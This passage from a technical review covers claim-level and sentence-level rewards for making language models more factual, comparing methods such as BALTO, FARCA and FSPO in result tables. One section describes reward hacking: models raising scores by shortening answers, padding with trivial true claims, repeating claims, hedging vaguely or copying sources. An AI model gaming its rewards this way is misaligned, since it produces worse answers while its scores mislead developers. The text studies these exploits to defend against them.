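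Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and also reran the 2023 method on it. The first three columns give percentages of correct sentences or facts.

| Training | Test questions, judged by ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Correct facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 | 16.8 |
| 2023 method | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 | 15.9 |
| DPO on whole responses | 68.4 | 23.4 | not reported | not reported |
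| DPO on selected sentences | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 12.2 |

Selecting sentences added 9 points when measured with ANAH-v2 but only 2 with FActScore. The FActScore figure is the safer estimate because ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training data. The biographies became more accurate partly because they contained fewer facts. Wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct facts also fell by more than a quarter.

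The responses also have to come from the model being trained. When another model wrote them, the ANAH-v2 score was only 59.4. When Llama wrote the preferred responses with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4, which is worse than no training. Those preferred responses were probably more accurate, so good labels can't compensate for text the model would not have written unaided.

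### Comparing units directly

Two studies from 2026 compare units within reinforcement learning. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in a model's written reasoning and applied each verdict to the words that made the claim. A second, otherwise identical version averaged the signals in each sentence and applied the average to all its words. They used Qwen2.5 3B and averaged the scores over four tests of factual accuracy.

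| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Rewards for format and correct final answers only | 23.2 |
| With verdicts applied to sentences | 24.4 |
| With verdicts applied to the words of each claim | 25.4 |

This is the cleanest comparison of sentences with claims, because both versions used the same verdicts. The smaller unit added about one point on a small model, which is close to half of the total gain from the verdicts but still modest.

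Larger differences appear in *BALTO*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), which covers answers that have to agree with supplied documents. On FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions, only 2.8 per cent of the tokens in an average response were wrong, so a penalty on a whole response falls almost entirely on words that are not. BALTO penalises only the wrong words. If a response has N<sup>−</sup> wrong tokens and N<sup>+</sup> tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

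- −1 for each wrong token
- N<sup>−</sup>/N<sup>+</sup> for each token in a supported claim
- 0 for everything else.

These rewards add up to zero. In the Harrow Bridge response, if each word were one token, "40,000" would get −1 and each of the 18 supported words would get 1/18. A response with no errors gets no signal, which removes any incentive to add safe claims.

The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on FinLLM-Eval. "Supported" is the share of responses with no unsupported claim, and "full" is the share making at least as many claims as the untrained model's response. The last column is the product of the two.

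| Signal | Supported | Full | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.6 | 100 by definition | 34.6 |
| Whole response, yes or no | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| Whole response, share of claims supported | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| The same, reversed for claims whose verdict conflicts with it | 59.4 | 82.0 | 48.7 |
| BALTO, penalising whole claims | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| BALTO, penalising wrong words | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
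| BALTO, without rewards for supported words | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |

The fourth row follows *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), whose method, FSPO, reverses the signal for sentences. Li and colleagues applied it to claims, so their study has no true sentence-level design.

Using a smaller unit was not enough by itself. Penalising whole claims did worse than giving the response one graded score, and penalising only the wrong words without rewarding the supported ones did worst. A model penalised for a whole claim because it got a revenue figure wrong probably learns to avoid discussing revenue. Without rewards to balance the penalties, a model learns to say less overall.

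There are reasons to be cautious about BALTO's lead. The same model judged claims in training and in the test. With Llama 3.1 8B, BALTO only narrowly beat FSPO on this dataset, by 48.4 to 47.3. With Qwen3 4B, BALTO scored 37.3, below the untrained model's 57.1, although the product favours the untrained model because its own responses set the standard for "full". For the same model and dataset, a separate judge preferred the answers from graded whole-response training to BALTO's in 58 per cent of comparisons.

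### Matching a claim to its words

The claim designs depend on finding the words that each claim came from, and they most easily go wrong at this step. To make the traffic claim stand alone, a splitter will replace "It" in the second sentence with the bridge's name, giving "The Harrow Bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day". A program that looks for this claim's words in the response finds "The Harrow Bridge" in the first sentence and would penalise those words, although that sentence is true.

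Xie and colleagues ask GPT-4o to return the source words along with each claim, then use a rule-based program to catch such errors. If a name occurs several times in a sentence, the program matches from left to right, so that a later claim can't attach to an earlier occurrence. When a claim replaces a pronoun with a name, the program checks that the name is matched to that pronoun. When two claims share words, as both claims in the second sentence share "It", the program gives those words the average of the two signals. It discards any claim it can't place. It placed 98.3 per cent of the claims, though that figure doesn't measure how many it placed correctly.

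Li and colleagues avoid most of the rewriting problem by having the verifier copy the wrong words from the response word for word. A program then searches the response for the copied string, first exactly and then ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. Another step maps the matched characters to the tokens the model generated, because tokenizing the finished text again can produce different ones. In 90 samples checked by people, 94.6 per cent of the words marked as wrong were wrong, and the verifier had marked 89.8 per cent of the wrong words. These figures cover only claims that the verifier had correctly rejected.

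A sentence is much easier to trace to its tokens. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) records which sentence each token belongs to. *ElementCheck* (2026) starts with a list of rewritten claims and matches them to sentences afterwards, by ranking the sentences by similarity and asking a model to confirm the match. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model writes its answer as a list of claims, each with a stated confidence, so the words of every claim are known from the start. This works only if a list is an acceptable answer or a later step turns it into prose.

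Matching errors do more harm when they penalise supported tokens than when they leave wrong tokens unpenalised. Li and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting BALTO's labels on FinLLM-Eval. The product fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when 20 per cent of the wrong tokens went unpenalised, and to 33.2 when 20 per cent of the supported tokens were penalised. Supported tokens greatly outnumber wrong ones, so the second change affected many more tokens, which may explain much of the difference. Either way, a developer who isn't sure which words a verdict applies to does better to give them no signal.

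### How models exploit the scores

A score based on the truth of individual claims measures only part of what makes an answer good, and training can raise the score while making answers worse in other ways. The simplest way for a model to raise its score is to say less. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with 49 true claims and one false one.

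In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a reward for the whole response that has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · 1[the answer beats a reference answer]

T is the number of claims and F is the number that web searches support. The first part, F/(T+1), is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which slightly favours longer answers. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is supported, while an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82. The second part rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with the untrained model's answer to the same question. This comparison is meant to catch irrelevant answers, but it measures overall quality.

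Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column gives how often GPT-4o judged the new answers better than the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
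| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The reward for precision and detail produced the most accurate answers but the least popular ones, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration lawyer and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely stopped this, but a larger weight on detail brought it back. The evidence for the remedy is a little circular, because the training reward and the final test both relied on a model to judge whether the new answer beat the old one, though they used different models.

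Counting what an answer leaves out is another remedy for short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of verified facts for each question and marks each fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. A reward can then combine this coverage with precision, usually by taking their harmonic mean. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) points out that when coverage is low, the model then gains little by removing false claims. If an answer covers 20 per cent of the checklist, raising its precision from 60 to 90 per cent raises the harmonic mean only from 0.30 to 0.33. At 80 per cent coverage, the same improvement raises it from 0.69 to 0.85.

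Preference training can limit shortening by using pairs of answers with similar lengths. Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO model using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10 per cent. Its answers contained 25.7 supported claims on average, slightly more than the untrained model's 23.5. However, GPT-4o preferred them only 37.8 per cent of the time, so matching lengths did not improve their quality.

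Several methods try to keep models from gaining reward through trivial claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* subtracts a fixed penalty ε for each claim, so a true claim scores 1 − ε and a false one scores −ε. This discourages claims whose chance of being true is below ε. It does little against padding, because an obvious truth still gets nearly the full reward, so the method relies on separate relevance thresholds to exclude such answers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding directly by crediting a sentence only if it is correct and necessary. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) removes sentences that a verifier would accept given only the question. It also describes a related exploit, in which models copy from the source documents to guarantee agreement with them, and reports that common defences only shifted the problem elsewhere.

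Repetition can distort any score based on a rate. If one claim in four is false, stating each of the three true ones three times lowers the error rate from 25 to 10 per cent. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, groups claims that mean the same and counts each group once, which would return the rate to 25 per cent. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem when each sentence of a model's reasoning was given a reward of +1 or −1. The model began to write correct steps that added nothing, which the paper addresses by penalising sentences that keep returning to the same point.

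Vagueness is harder to stop, because a vague claim can be perfectly true. "The Harrow Bridge carries a lot of traffic" would pass any verifier. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this from training models to describe another model's internal activity in words. Penalising false claims throughout training did reduce them, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, multiplies the reward by

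exp(−c · max(0, n − n<sub>free</sub>))

where n is the number of hedges, n<sub>free</sub> is the number allowed, and c sets how steep the penalty is. A caption of 150 to 300 words gets one to three hedges free. A fixed allowance makes some sense for captions, since the picture is there to look at. For questions of fact it would also penalise a model for admitting real doubt, and it can't detect a claim like the one about traffic, which contains no hedge.

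### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tested five published methods, including Chen and colleagues' method and FactAlign, which adds sentence labels to labels on whole responses. None of the published results fully replicated. When Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested the resulting models on the same questions, they found only two significant improvements. One came from a method that had learned to answer requests for biographies in a few words. The other was a gain of 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Chen and colleagues' method on biographies, after a filter had removed irrelevant claims.

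The test put the methods at a disadvantage. It trained small add-on adapters instead of the full models, ran each method once, and used smaller training budgets than the original papers. In the reproduction of Chen and colleagues' own set-up, training lasted a tenth as long as in the original, and precision on biographies rose only from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent. This is weak evidence about what the full training would do, but it suggests that the gains require a lot of training.

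Amatya and colleagues also checked for padding with true but irrelevant claims. They found it in 36 per cent of the biographies from Chen and colleagues' method, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. However, it also appeared in 36 to 46 per cent of biographies from the other methods that produced full-length answers, so the short training run had not made padding more common. The filter for irrelevant claims was unreliable. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed, about 99 per cent of those it kept were relevant, but only 55 per cent of those it removed were irrelevant.

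The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web searches lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking. A reward based on such verdicts therefore also depends on which evidence is used.

### Checking claims while the model trains

Reinforcement learning requires checking new responses at every step, and checking them claim by claim is slow. VeriScore, the method Chen and colleagues used, originally took about two minutes per response. They cut this to under five seconds by sending all the claims and searches for a response at once instead of one after another. Checking the roughly 15,700 responses in their training one at a time would have taken 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. Verification still occupied 32 of the 72 GPUs in use.

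Verification takes less time when the evidence comes with the question. BALTO needs no web searches, and computing rewards took about a third of its total training time. Asking the verifier to copy out the wrong words, as well as judge the claims, added only about 1 per cent to that total.

A smaller verifier also saves time but makes more mistakes. Xie and colleagues used a small open one, HHEM-2.1, and gave less weight to verdicts that seemed unreliable. To find these, they removed the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and ran the verifier again. If the score hardly changed, the verdict had probably not depended on that evidence, so they reduced the verdict's weight. Without this step, the average score fell from 25.4 to 24.4, the same drop as when they applied the verdicts to whole sentences. But an invented detail that the evidence never mentions gets a low score both times,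 so their formula gives it a weight of only about 0.31, while a claim that the evidence plainly contradicts can get a weight close to 1.

Other proposals avoid checking each claim separately against documents. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trains a small model to estimate whether a claim falls within what the original model reliably knows. *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its reward from the internal activity of the original model, Gemma 3 12B, as it processes the new text. It doesn't use the activity of the model being trained, because that model could learn to change the signal instead of the text. Like the probe that filtered fine-tuning text, both methods judge claims by the original model's knowledge, so they can't correct that model's mistakes.

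### One yes-or-no reward per response

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) labels the whole response instead of individual claims. A verifier reads the response with retrieved documents and returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The paper argues that this simple signal is less noisy than a score combined from many uncertain verdicts. The method also avoids having to match claims back to the text, and repeating true claims or adding trivial ones does not increase the reward.

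However, this reward discourages detail, as the strict rule for labelling sentences does, and only a penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps the answers at their old length. The model can also learn little from long answers. If 2.6 per cent of responses are wholly true, as in the earlier calculation for biographies, every response will fail in 81 per cent of groups of eight. GRPO only compares responses within a group, so the model would learn nothing from those groups.

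Li and colleagues' results fit this, though their yes-or-no reward was stricter because it also failed responses for claims that the documents didn't mention. On FinLLM-Eval, this reward made Qwen3 8B almost as accurate as the graded score did, but only 39 per cent of responses kept as many claims as the untrained model's, compared with 51 per cent under the graded score. On ConFiQA, which asks questions about documents that contradict well-known facts, Qwen3 4B scored 94.2 with the yes-or-no reward, within a point of BALTO, and 81.7 with the graded one.
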